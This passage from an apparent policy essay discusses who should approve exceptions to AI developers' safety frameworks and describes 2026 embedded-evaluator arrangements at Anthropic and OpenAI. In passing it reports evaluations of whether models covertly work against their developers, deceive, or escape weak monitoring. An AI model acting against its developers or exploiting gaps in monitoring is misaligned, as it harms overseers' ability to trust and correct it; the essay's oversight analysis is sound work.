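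Releasing the model would put copies on more servers and give more people access, but even if the approver refuses the release, a single employee could still copy the existing weights. The approver therefore also asks the developer to move them to an isolated network that very few people can reach. The case shows a fault in the rule, which should have applied when the model first showed the ability, not when it was released. The register records this fault for whoever next revises the framework.

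The developer can wait eight weeks or release a weaker model. If a few of its machines already meet the rule, it can serve a small number of customers from those without an exception. It may ask the approver to reconsider if it finds a significant new fact, but it cannot have the board change the rule for this model.

### Who could approve a request?

A board of directors has the clearest power to refuse an exception. But directors are also responsible for the company's commercial success, and they get most of their information from managers. A committee of directors with its own technical staff would be better placed to decide, though a request that arrives four days before a deadline, like the one about the broken cooling system, would still be hard for it to handle.

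A regulator would be more independent, but it would need a new law to grant relief from a company's own framework. It would also be slow, as the FAA is with petitions, and few officials know how a developer trained a particular model. A law could instead require a developer to notify the regulator of any relief its own approver has granted, and give the regulator a few days to object. The developer could then act fairly quickly, but the regulator would have the final decision.

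Evaluators who work inside the companies know more than either. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) added that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

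OpenAI followed a month later with narrower arrangements, which it set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the monitoring of models |
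| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behavior such as deception; six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

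None of these announcements gives an evaluator the power to stop a release or grant an exception. The evaluators investigate and publish, and the companies limit what they can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may use what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise describes the conditions its staff will work under. OpenAI can also ask for delays in publication, so a report on a ten-day exception might appear after the exception had ended.

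Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on the missing material. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted report, Anthropic declined because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Pip White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, accepted in its reply that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." An exception based on such evidence would be just as hard for outsiders to check, even if the developer published the decision promptly.

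Even so, evaluators have disagreed with their host in public. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on AI doing AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then.

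Another review of the same report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the danger that models might act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that this risk was low too, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded. They worked only from the internal report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

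Those reviews partly answer Gyges (2026), who had argued a month earlier in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges pointed to social ties between METR's staff and AI companies, which METR had disclosed, and to funding that he traced indirectly to investors in Anthropic. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which he considered equivalent to money. He also doubted that an organization of about 35 people could monitor a company with thousands. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Free use of a model seems a minor problem, because nobody can test a model without using it. The social ties are harder to dismiss, and a stricter rule on conflicts of interest, like the one for accountants, would be a small burden.

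Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiner. A critical review published in October does not show that METR would refuse a launch planned for the next morning if it knew the company could end the arrangement. Making evaluators decide is also risky because an evaluator that has approved an exception has a reason to think it was safe and can no longer review it from outside.

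The arrangement most likely to work now would split the job among three groups. Embedded evaluators would examine the evidence, and no relief could start without their agreement. A committee of directors would make the decision and answer for it, and different evaluators would later review a sample of the grants. The company could put this in a contract under which all relief lapses if it dismisses the evaluators or cuts their access. It could still end the contract, but it would then have to comply fully and at once with every rule it had been excused from.
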